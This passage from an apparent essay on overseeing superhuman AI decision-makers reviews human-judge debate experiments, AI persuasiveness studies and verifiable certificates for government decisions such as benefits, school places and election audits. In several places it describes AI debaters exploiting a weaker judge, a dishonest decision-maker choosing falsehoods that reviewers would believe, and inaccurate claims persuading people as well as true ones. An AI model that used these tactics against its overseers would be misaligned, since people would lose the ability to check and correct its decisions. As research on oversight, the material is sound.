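*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments on debate with human judges, which involved 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate about it between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The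 share of right answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Another group heard from a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement. That group's score went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

Hearing both sides therefore helped, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is not much better than chance. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by balancing the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Even so, an appeal panel with this accuracy would be wrong in about two cases out of five.

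Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when judges discussed the case after the debate (63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it). The hospital panel might therefore do well to write down three separate verdicts before its members talk to one another. It could also consider how confident its members are, because judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges.

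An experiment on claims about COVID-19 produced a similar pattern. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to about 70 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 points.

The evidence on replacing the panel with AI reviewers is mixed. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to language models weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be chance. The researchers also put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and instructed some to start with false beliefs. A copy that alone had the right answer gave it up in 26 per cent of discussions, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it in only 18 per cent.

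### Why the early results looked better

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments in which debate clearly helped people. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and they had not. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so that judges could rely on them. Judges got 84 per cent right after a debate and 74 per cent right after questioning a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges did equally well with both methods.

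*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories with stronger AI debaters. People got 88 per cent right after a debate, 78 per cent after talking to one adviser, and 60 per cent with no help. The researchers also tested the effect of selecting more persuasive arguments, this time with language models as judges. The judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. This is probably the best experimental evidence for giving the woman with the bad hip a challenger, since a superhuman decision-maker would presumably be very persuasive.

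The stories may explain the high scores, though, because the debaters knew something the judges didn't and could prove part of it with a quotation. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate with weak language models judging stronger ones. According to Carro and colleagues, debate in those tests did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. Carro's own debaters had no hidden text either.

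### Checking with an assistant's help

An appeal panel will often have a single answer and some time to look into it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, hired 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers knew that the model was usually but not always right. For each question, they read its answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

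Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written. For a question about translating "I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, one item on the list was to find out exactly what the word *klaku* means. Whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that at least one suggestion would probably help a non-expert make progress towards the right answer. But people with the list got 73 per cent right and people without it got 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Each freelancer had spent up to 16 hours on research and would have done about as well by accepting every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

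In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned an AI system and answered 71 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the system alone. Showing people arguments for both answers didn't improve their overall score, but it helped when the system was wrong. In 72 conversations, the person reached the right answer even though the system had got it wrong at first. In 40 of these, the person had noticed contradictions in the system's answers or had pieced the right answer together from several questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a system that can stay consistent.

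Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker judged 87.7 per cent of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and the average person 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker's confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

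The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on these hard sentences, with about 70 people for each. Only showing people web search results and quoted passages, without the AI checker's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved their overall accuracy. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the checker's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the checker was right, but made people less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both verdicts, like a one-round debate, made no difference.

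Jain and colleagues reached 91.3 per cent accuracy by letting the AI checker handle the sentences it was confident about and giving the rest to people with evidence. This was better than either did alone, because the checker had a weakness where people did better. A superhuman planner may have no such weakness, or may be unable to identify it. By a later round, practice had raised people's unaided accuracy over the whole set from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate on the hard sentences. Tools that help new panel members may therefore hinder them as they gain experience.

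Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already found the same weakness for explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They gave 80 people claims based on Wikipedia that other people had written to be hard to judge. Unaided, people got 59 per cent right. With ten relevant passages they got 73 per cent right, and with a paragraph of explanation from ChatGPT, 74 per cent. The passages took them two and a half minutes per claim and the explanation only one. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it got only 35 per cent right, compared with 54 per cent for people who had read the passages. People given both took as long as those given only the passages, and still got only 43 per cent right when the explanation was wrong.

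Explanations may be safer when they stay close to the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who saw explanations that quoted relevant passages and described how those passages supported the AI system's prediction did not follow wrong advice more often than people who saw no explanation. According to the paper, someone could still mislead people by quoting selectively.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

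*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI system's answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached that answer. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier studies, looking for cases in which a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Most of these explanations showed which factors had most influenced a prediction, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The team did better than either alone in only three of the 24, and in those three it did just as well without the explanation. In the other five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the team did better than either alone every time.

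One of the five was about mazes. The AI system says whether there is a way through and highlights a path, which a person can trace with a finger much faster than they could solve the maze. Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate for a problem in NP, and it has the same limits. If the path runs into a wall, the maze may still have another way out. A path to one exit doesn't show that this exit is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld expect people could check this if the system drew the shortest path to all three exits. But somebody would still have to confirm that each path was the shortest, which is the same problem as proving that no better hospital plan exists.

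The later experiments mostly fit the theory. Jain's quoted passages helped people check a sentence, while the AI checker's verdict only gave them a conclusion. Si's passages helped people more than the explanation did when the explanation was wrong. The list of things to look up in Recchia's experiment fits less well, because it was meant to make checking easier but didn't help. Fok and Weld could reply that the list gave people questions and left them to find the answers. That may be true, but the theory can't be tested if any help that fails is judged afterwards not to have made checking easier.

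One of the five successes is also doubtful. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to an AI system beat both the system and unaided people on hard questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did worse when they talked to the system for more than one turn. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the system's answers to the rest. That strategy can beat both the system and unaided people without anyone checking the system's answers, but it stops working once the system can answer every question the people can.

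Fok and Weld also set a higher standard than an appeal needs. The panel has to overturn some of the hospital system's wrong decisions without overturning many of the right ones, but it doesn't have to make better decisions than the system overall.

Two other groups tried to make the work easier to check. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2020, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Zhang and colleagues report that the judges could spot some invalid arguments, but that their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This casts doubt on the assumption, in the theorems about debate, that a person will judge the last step correctly.

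Kirchner and colleagues had more success in 2024 by training a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. According to Zhang and colleagues, people under time pressure also found these solutions easier to check. A government could train its decision-making system in the same way, but the system might learn to exploit the checker instead. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

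### How persuasive AI systems are

Without a certificate, the panel would have to decide whether the decision-maker's case is convincing, and the decision-maker would be a very strong advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in about 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

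The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. Practising against the AI system that had beaten them raised the debaters' effect only slightly, to 9.7 points. Nineteen professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. In a final test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

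The AI systems' advantage seems to come from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

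A tribunal could limit how much each side may write, as many courts already do, and make the decision-maker wait before replying. But even a slowed-down system was as persuasive as coached champions. Most of the persuasive effect wore off within ten months, but that wouldn't help an appellant whose panel ruled the same afternoon.

These conversations were about matters of opinion, and nobody argued the other side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested questions of fact. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued either for or against it. The systems could move beliefs substantially in both directions, and the truth had no consistent advantage, although arguing against the theory produced more of the very large changes. A later correction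 undid the effect of arguing for the theory. For an appeal, this last result matters most, because it suggests that a panel can recover from a false argument if somebody gets to answer it.

### Checking without being convinced

One of the claims in Si's experiment was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. He ranks fifth. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue both sides, both arguments cited Wikipedia, one as ranking him third and the other as ranking him fifth. Someone who reads only the two arguments has little to judge them by except how convincing they sound, and convincingness was the most common reason people gave for their choices in this part of the experiment. A reader can check Torre's rank without relying on either argument by counting down a list of managers ordered by wins.

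Looking someone up is a check, while choosing the better argument is a judgement. The result of a check doesn't depend on whether the decision-maker has persuaded the person doing it. A panel can tell the two apart by asking whether a clerk who had heard none of the arguments would get the same answer. Adding up a surgeon's minutes for Monday and comparing the total with the limit passes this test. Deciding whether the system had good reasons to prefer one person over another doesn't. For the same reason, answers that only clarify something don't count as evidence in the procedure Zhang and colleagues propose.

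People make mistakes in checks too, but those mistakes are easier to fix. A second clerk will probably catch the first clerk's addition error, whereas an argument the decision-maker used to convince one panel member of a false conclusion may well convince the other two.

Many tasks require both checking and judgement. In the story debates, the software checked that quotations were genuine, but the debaters chose what to quote and the judge had to decide what it implied. Michael and colleagues attributed 52 per cent of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. A panel that checks only the facts the decision-maker picks out could get every check right and still reach the wrong result, so the appellant or her challenger should be able to choose some of the checks.

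Reviewers don't always look for useful checks on their own. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers held workshops where people with subject expertise oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks, then realised they couldn't finish. Some groups later decided to focus on the tests most likely to be wrongly graded, such as those with no marks or full marks.

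### What the experiments can't settle

All these tasks were short. Carro's participants read a few hundred words, and Recchia's freelancers had 20 minutes per question, while a real appeal may involve thousands of pages. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the subject was unfamiliar, and that they didn't require long chains of reasoning. Their debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned, whereas a dishonest decision-maker could look for the falsehood its reviewers were most likely to believe.

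The researchers also needed to know the right answers to score people. This limits them to questions that some human can already settle, which are the cases where an appeal could call in a human expert. Without a proof, nobody can score a panel this way on whether a superhuman plan was the best possible.

The AI systems were not much more capable than the people checking them, either. GPT-4 got a quarter of Recchia's questions wrong. Khan's debaters knew more than the judges mainly because they had read a story, which the judges could have read in an hour. The gap between a panel and a superhuman planner would be of a different kind, and the limited evidence suggests that wider gaps make oversight harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of four games, including debate, in which a weaker AI system oversaw a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given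 gap in ability, but oversight failed more often in every game as the stronger system improved.

None of these experiments tested the kind of certificate the hospital panel would use. The maze study comes closest, but its AI system wasn't trying to make people misread the path. Researchers could give panels hospital plans with planted faults and a certificate for each disputed decision, while a capable AI system tried to distract them from the sums, with no limits on what it could say. The share of faults the panels caught would be a first estimate of how reliable people are at this kind of checking, although their reliability in the worst case could be lower.

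## Which government decisions can carry a checkable justification

The last premise of the argument for certificates is that a certificate proves what the appellant disputes. An appellant can object to the standard, to the facts, to the claim that nothing better was possible, or to one detail on which the whole result depends. A government decision fully supports the premise only if it passes four tests:

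1. The standard is settled, and somebody can write it down exactly.
2. People other than the decision-maker can establish the facts it used.
3. A short certificate exists for the claim the decision-maker makes, including any claim that nothing better was available.
4. The result stays the same if a few of the facts or judgements are wrong.

Few decisions pass or fail as a whole. Most combine parts that a clerk could check with parts that nobody could.

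### Taxes and benefits

Legislatures write much of tax and benefit law as arithmetic, which programmers can turn into code. When French researchers rewrote the rules on family benefits in Catala, a programming language they had designed for statutes, they found a bug in the official calculator. Decisions under such rules also avoid the hardest part of the third test, because an exact rule gives one right answer and the decision-maker doesn't have to prove that no better one exists.

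The difficulty comes from words that legislators leave vague. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but no one can determine from the rule alone whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this feature of language *open texture*. He thought legislators could never fully remove it, because they can't foresee every case.

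Benefit law has many such terms. A claimant may lose money if she lives with someone as a couple, so an official has to decide whether a lodger who shares her meals and holidays is really her partner. An automated decision-maker can certify that the payment is correct if he is her partner, but it can't certify the relationship itself.

A legislature can replace a vague term with an exact one. Britain pays carer's allowance to people who provide at least 35 hours of care a week. That is easier to check than "substantial care", but it excludes someone who provides 34 hours of demanding care. Exact limits can also make the result depend on a small error, such as a mistake on one payslip. In 2024, a carer who earned a penny more than the weekly limit lost the whole payment.

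Alternatively, an official can decide the vague point alone, and the system can certify everything that follows from her answer. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, gives a reason to prefer this. A driver can break a speed limit and argue about the penalty later, but someone without the password can't log in. Rules that code enforces tend to work like the password. Hicks draws on the legal scholar Laurence Diver, who argues that people have to make such rules legitimate when they design them, because there is little scope to reinterpret code afterwards. A government that wanted to certify more decisions would be tempted to turn vague standards into exact rules. Doing so would lose some of the law's ability to deal with unexpected cases.

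### School places and organs

In many cities, parents rank schools and each school has an order of priority for children, based for example on distance. By one common definition, the assignment is fair if no child is refused a school she prefers to her own while a child with lower priority there gets in. A refusal then needs only a short certificate. If the last place at Hill School went to a child who lives 1.2 miles away, and the appellant's son lives 1.4 miles away, he didn't qualify. The appeal panel would also need proof that nobody from further away got in, which officials could give by sealing the list of applicants in advance. *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a survey, describes an algorithm that explains one participant's result in a matching instead of the whole outcome, and a method for explaining why a schedule didn't give someone the shifts they wanted.

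But this kind of fairness can leave some children worse off than necessary. Suppose Maya has a place at Hill but prefers River, while Noor has a place at River but prefers Hill. Swapping would make both happier without moving any other child. But Tom, who ended up at Park School, also wanted Hill and lives closer to it than Noor does, so the swap would be unfair to him. The decision-maker could certify the original places as fair, or the swapped places as better for two children and worse for none, but not both, and calculation can't settle which standard to use.

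Organ programmes typically rank patients by points for factors such as waiting time, tissue match and urgency. The total is easy to check, but doctors supply many of the facts behind it. In 2012 German investigators found that doctors had exaggerated how sick some patients were to move them up the waiting list for livers. A certificate that the ranking followed from the reported facts would still have passed, even though some of those facts were false.

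Some organ allocation decisions do have short proofs that nothing better was possible. In a kidney exchange, two patients whose own donors don't match them swap donors. Suppose nine patient-donor pairs have joined, and every compatible swap involves either the second pair or the fifth. Each pair can swap only once, so at most two swaps are possible. Mathematicians showed in the 1950s that when pairs exchange two at a time, there is always a nearly as simple proof of the maximum number of swaps. If three pairs can also exchange in a circle, the problem becomes NP-complete, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works in every case.

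### Counting votes

Election officials already publish something close to a certificate. In a *risk-limiting audit*, which the statistician Philip Stark first proposed in 2008, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand. If the reported winner didn't win, the chance that the audit fails to detect the error is at most a fixed figure called the *risk limit*.

Suppose the winner's reported margin is 1 per cent of the ballots. A vote for the loser that a machine credits to the winner changes the margin by two, so the result can be wrong only if the machines misread at least one ballot in 200. The calculation is then the same as for the hospital plan with one fault among 200 requirements. If the machines did misread that many, the chance that 598 random ballots would all match their electronic records is below 5 per cent. In *Doing More With Less*, Ek, Blom and colleagues (2025) study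 an audit of this kind, which checks only whether each record matches its ballot. They say it is easier to explain than some other methods but needs larger samples.

A practical audit also has to allow for some innocent errors. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, cite an estimate that such an audit must check around 1,200 ballots for a 1 per cent margin and a 5 per cent risk limit. That number doesn't depend on how many people voted, but it applies only if auditors can find the paper ballot behind each record. If they can only compare the totals of whole batches, the same audit in Connecticut would have to check more than 500,000 ballots.

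In November 2026, Georgia's counties audited 20 contests at a 5 per cent risk limit by hand-counting 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that 99.98 per cent of votes matched the machine count. Whole batches match exactly less often. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024), 381 of 442 batches matched exactly in the 2024 presidential election, and the differences in the rest came largely from mistakes by the people counting. The audit still confirmed the result because it doesn't need a perfect count.

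The law also settles what a correct result is, since *Georgia Statutes § 21-2-498* defines an incorrect outcome as one that differs from what a manual recount of the paper ballots would find. The statute caps the risk limit at 6 per cent in 2026 and 5 per cent from 2028. As for the facts, Georgia published the machine totals for every batch in 2024, and an official posted a hash of the file, so anyone can confirm that the audit started with these totals.

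Auditors need a list of how many ballots each batch contains, and errors in it about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit's guarantee. Officials can't take the list from the machines they are auditing, so they usually count every batch by hand. In Fuller and colleagues' model, this counting takes 95 to 99 per cent of the total audit time in large states with moderate margins. They propose estimating the size of each batch by weighing or measuring the stack, then counting a random few batches to test the machines' figures. They calculate that, for California with a 3 per cent margin, this would make an audit that compares individual ballots about 438 times faster.

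Ballot secrecy also makes checking harder. Machines that voters feed themselves shuffle the ballots to protect secrecy, so finding the paper ballot behind a particular record can mean searching a whole batch. Fuller and colleagues propose drawing a paper ballot first and using a number printed on it to look up the record. A cheat could print the same number on several ballots, which would leave some false records with no ballot to draw, so auditors also have to look for repeated numbers.

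The margin measures how robust the result is. When it halves, an audit that compares individual ballots with their records needs about twice as many ballots, while one that only samples votes needs about four times as many. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024), the closest of the contests chosen for audit determines how many ballots officials examine. Georgia counted every ballot by hand in its 2020 presidential election. The Carter Center, which observed the process, said the margin was so narrow that retrieving a sample would have been more trouble than counting everything.

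The claim that a party won a parliamentary majority can be more robust than the results in the closest seats. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) describes a way to certify such a claim. Auditors can shift their effort between seats as they go. For India's 2014 election, in which more than 500 million people voted, the paper estimates that auditors would need to compare on the order of thousands of ballots with records.

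Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to choose the ballots. In the Senate race, Democrat James Talarico had beaten Republican Ken Paxton by 12 points. For Paxton to have really won, the machines must have misread at least 6 per cent of the ballots. If auditors could match ballots to records, a random sample of 49 would have less than a 5 per cent chance of showing no errors when that many ballots had been misread.

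That didn't persuade everyone. The activist Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and wanted a hand count of the whole race. The journalist Lara Logan also wanted a full count, and an investigation into whether the voters were eligible. The critics are wrong about the statistics, although a certificate that people don't trust may still not settle an argument. The audit doesn't test eligibility, because it treats every ballot in the box as valid.

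### Drawing electoral districts

A panel can easily check that a map's districts have equal populations and that each is in one piece. But two maps that pass these checks can produce different winners. Suppose nine towns of equal size form three districts, and five towns vote Green and four vote Blue. If two of the districts each contain two Blue towns and one Green town, Blue wins two of the three seats. If one district contains three Blue towns, Green wins the other two. Both maps pass the checks if the towns are located so that each district is in one piece.

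In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot decide complaints about partisan electoral maps, because they have no manageable standard for how much partisanship is too much. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, citing evidence from North Carolina. An expert had used a computer to draw 3,000 maps by the state's non-partisan criteria, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the official map.

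A decision-maker could use the same method to certify that its map is typical of the maps a neutral procedure would draw. This guards against the worst abuses, but whoever writes the criteria for the neutral procedure influences the result, and a typical map may still disadvantage a party whose voters all live in a few cities.

### Pollution limits and new drugs

A regulator can require a company to publish its plan for analysing a drug trial before the results come in. The company could then prove that it had applied the plan to a sealed set of records. The regulator would know that nobody had changed the analysis to get a more favourable result, but somebody would still have to visit the hospitals to check that the patients existed and took the drug.

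Many trials do badly on robustness. In 2014 Michael Walsh and colleagues examined 399 trials from leading medical journals that had found a statistically significant effect. They counted how many patients' outcomes would have to change for each effect to lose its significance. The median was eight. In about half the trials, this number was smaller than the number of patients the researchers had lost track of.

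Even a solid result doesn't settle whether to approve the drug. Suppose it prevents 30 deaths per 1,000 patients and causes 20 serious bleeds. The panel can check those numbers, but it can't calculate how many bleeds are worth preventing one death unless somebody has already set the rate. Similarly, if a strict pollution limit prevents 150 deaths a year for £1.2 billion and a looser one prevents 120 for £600 million, each of the extra 30 deaths prevented costs £20 million, and somebody has to decide whether that is too much.

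### Interest rates and epidemics

A decision-maker can certify that it followed a formula. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed one for interest rates. It adds 2 to the inflation rate, then adds half the amount by which inflation exceeds 2 per cent and half the *output gap*, the percentage by which the economy is producing more than it can sustain. If inflation is 4 per cent and the output gap is 1 per cent, the formula gives 7.5 per cent. But nobody can observe the output gap, and economists revise their estimates of it for years. If the gap is really −1 per cent, the formula gives 6.5 per cent.

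A mortgage holder would probably say the rate was wrong whatever the formula gave. To refute her, the decision-maker would have to show what would have happened at every other rate. Governments accept this weakness in central banks because they can watch a bank's performance over time and take away its powers. Rost argues that this kind of delegation may be reversed with a superintelligent agent, which would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it.

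Closing schools in an epidemic raises similar problems. If the law allows closure when infections exceed 200 per 100,000 people for a week, the panel can check the figures. But a parent who appeals will probably say that masks and open windows would have been enough. The panel can't check that claim, because no one can observe what would have happened that month if the schools had stayed open.

### Prison sentences and custody

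American federal courts use a table to suggest prison terms. A crime at offence level 20 by someone with little or no criminal record gives a range of 33 to 41 months. A certificate could show that officials had calculated the offence level and read the table correctly. In fraud cases the level depends partly on how much the victims lost, so a dispute over the accounts can add years to the suggested term. A defendant who says he deserves less than 33 months is disputing the table itself, and nobody can check what he deserves.

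Courts in many countries decide custody according to the best interests of the child. Nobody has written an exact version of that standard, and one would probably be worse than the vague version. Two experienced judges could reach opposite decisions without either making an identifiable mistake. A review panel could check that a decision respected earlier court orders or a ban on contact with a violent parent. Beyond that, whether the decision was right depends on how the child would have fared in the other home, which nobody will ever observe.

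### War, and health against defence

If the constitution requires a vote before a war, the panel can check that the vote took place. The rest of the decision fails every test. People disagree about when war is justified, the facts come from secret intelligence, and the enemy's response depends partly on what it thinks you will do. A single false report can also greatly affect the decision. Part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 was the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, which came almost entirely from one informant who later admitted he had made it up. Cryptography could have proved that nobody had altered his report, but not that the report was true.

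Dividing a budget between health and defence involves fewer secrets, but there is no common unit for comparing the value of a hip operation with that of a warship. A government can instead ask citizens what they want and certify that the budget follows from their answers, though this doesn't show that the spending is worthwhile.

*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) describes earlier research on justifying a winner by applying stated principles until only one option is left. Suppose five people rank three budgets, one favouring health, one defence and one schools.

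1. Three of them rank the budgets in a circle. One prefers health, then defence, then schools. Another prefers defence, then schools, then health, and the third prefers schools, then health, then defence. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must call this a three-way tie.
2. The other two voters both put health first, so health must win among them.
3. If two groups vote together, the winners should be the options that both groups would have chosen separately. Health is the only one.

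Anyone who accepts these principles has to accept the result, even without knowing how the decision-maker reached it. But different principles can give different results from the same votes. Suppose nine people vote on a health budget, a defence budget and an even split. Four rank them health, split, defence. Three rank them defence, split, health, and two rank them split, defence, health. Health wins if the winner is the option with the most first choices. The split wins if the winner must beat each rival in turn, because it beats health by five votes to four and defence by six to three. Defence wins if the two options with the most first choices go to a run-off, where it beats health by five to four. Each budget could therefore come with a correct certificate based on a different principle.

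Boehmer and colleagues want to show how much influence each voter had. Suppose 100 residents are choosing four projects. The 75 in the city all approve the same four city projects, and the 25 in the valleys approve only a valley clinic. The government funds three city projects and the clinic. A city resident complains that the government dropped a project with 75 supporters but funded a clinic with 25.

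We can answer him by imagining that every resident has 4p, each project costs £1, and residents can spend money only on projects they approve. The 75 city residents have £3 between them, which buys three of their projects and leaves nothing for the fourth. The 25 valley residents have £1, which buys the clinic. If the government had funded all four city projects, the city residents would have needed an average of 5⅓p each. The valley residents could have had no more than 4p each on average, because with more they could have bought the clinic. Each city resident would therefore have had, on average, at least a third more influence than each valley resident.

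Such an explanation fits any outcome, even if nobody knows how the decision-maker reached it, so it would suit a superhuman system. But several sets of payments can explain the same outcome. Boehmer and colleagues propose a method for choosing one set, and prove that no method can have all the properties they want. Their approach also assumes that a quarter of the voters should decide about a quarter of the result, which someone who believes in simple majority rule would reject. Voters may also object that the methods for justifying votes covered by *Explainability in Mechanism Design* reveal everybody's ballots.

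| Decision | What a certificate could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tax or benefit | The sum, and any exact condition the claimant fails | Whether a vague term applies, and whether the records are true |
| School place | Nobody with lower priority got the place | Whether the priorities are right |
| Organ | The points total, and the largest number of two-way swaps | Whether doctors reported honestly, and how many points each factor deserves |
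| Election count | The reported winner won, within a stated risk of error | Who was entitled to vote |
| District map | Equal populations and connected districts | Whether the map is fair |
| Pollution limit or drug | The analysis followed the published plan | Whether the benefit is worth the harm |
| Interest rate or closure | The decision followed a formula or legal threshold | Whether another measure would have worked better |
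| Sentence | The term is in the legal range | Whether the person deserves it |
| Custody | The decision respects legal bars and earlier orders | What is best for the child |
| War | The required vote took place | Whether to fight |
| Health and defence budget | The totals add up, and the division follows from the votes under a stated principle | Whether that is the right principle |

### When many decisions pass the same check

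Even where a certificate exists, it often allows more than one decision. A sentencing range of 33 to 41 months contains nine whole-month sentences, and an enormous number of maps have equal and connected districts. The certificate doesn't show why the decision-maker chose one of these options over the others.

Weak guarantees leave even more room. Suppose a hospital plan has 40,000 penalty points, and the decision-maker proves that this is within 0.8 per cent of the best possible score. The plan could then be up to 320 points worse than the best one. Leaving out an optional patient adds 300 points, so the plan could leave out somebody it had room for and still meet the guarantee.

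Human officials have this kind of freedom too, and people put up with it partly because thousands of officials use it in different ways. A judge who is harsh on young men affects only those who come before her, but if one system sentenced everyone, the same bias would reach every courtroom. The system could also give its critics longer sentences than its supporters, such as 41 months instead of 33.

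A legislature could add conditions until few options were left, but each condition could exclude good decisions. It could also require the system to choose among the options by lottery. If the lottery were fair and there were nine possible sentences, the chance of four critics in a row all getting the longest would be 1 in 6,561, so favouritism would be easier to detect if somebody reviewed many cases together. But for many decisions a lottery would discard useful judgement, since two lawful sentences are rarely equally suitable.

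People could instead choose from a list of options that all pass. If the decision-maker writes the list, though, it keeps most of the power, because it could offer three electoral maps that all favour the same party. The remedy is to let anyone else, including rival AI systems, add options, which the panel can check as easily as the decision-maker's. This would work less well for criminal sentences, where the options are already obvious and the hard part is choosing.

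### What should happen without a certificate?

The law also has to specify what happens to a decision that has no certificate. Suppose a decision-maker issues 1,000 decisions, 900 right and 100 wrong, and can certify 600 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. That leaves 400 uncertified decisions, 300 of which are right.

If uncertified decisions fail, the government loses 300 good decisions, and if they stand, 100 wrong ones take effect. It is better for them all to fail only if a wrong decision is more than three times as bad as the loss of a good one.

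As a third option, the law could return the 400 decisions to people. If people judged three quarters of them correctly, they would lose 75 good decisions and let 25 wrong ones through. This does less harm than either of the other rules when a wrong decision is between one and nine times as bad as the loss of a good one. The range shrinks quickly as people become less accurate. At 57.6 per cent accuracy, the figure Carro and colleagues measured after a debate, it is only about 2.2 to 4.1. If people are right half the time or less, returning the decisions to them is never the best rule.

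These sums treat the 1,000 decisions as fixed, but a decision-maker would respond to whichever rule the law adopted.

The best argument for letting uncertified decisions fail is that it would give the decision-maker a strong reason to find certificates. The 400 might fall to 200. The rule also suits decisions by the state to punish someone or take something away. Criminal courts already release people when the prosecution can't prove its case, even though some of those people are guilty.

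The rule does the most harm where good decisions rarely have proofs. Closures during an epidemic could save thousands of lives and still have no certificate. Over time, a government might come to prefer work that is easy to certify, such as mending roads, to work that isn't, such as preventing loneliness. Cancelling a decision also always leaves some other policy in force. If a change in the interest rate fails the check, the old rate remains, and nobody has certified that either.

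Election audits apply the rule less strictly. In Texas, if the sample doesn't provide enough confidence in the result, officials can examine more ballots, and the state can order a full recount by hand. A weak certificate therefore leads to more checking, not a cancelled election. This works because people can count every ballot if necessary. A hospital panel has no such fallback, because it can't make a superhuman plan by hand.

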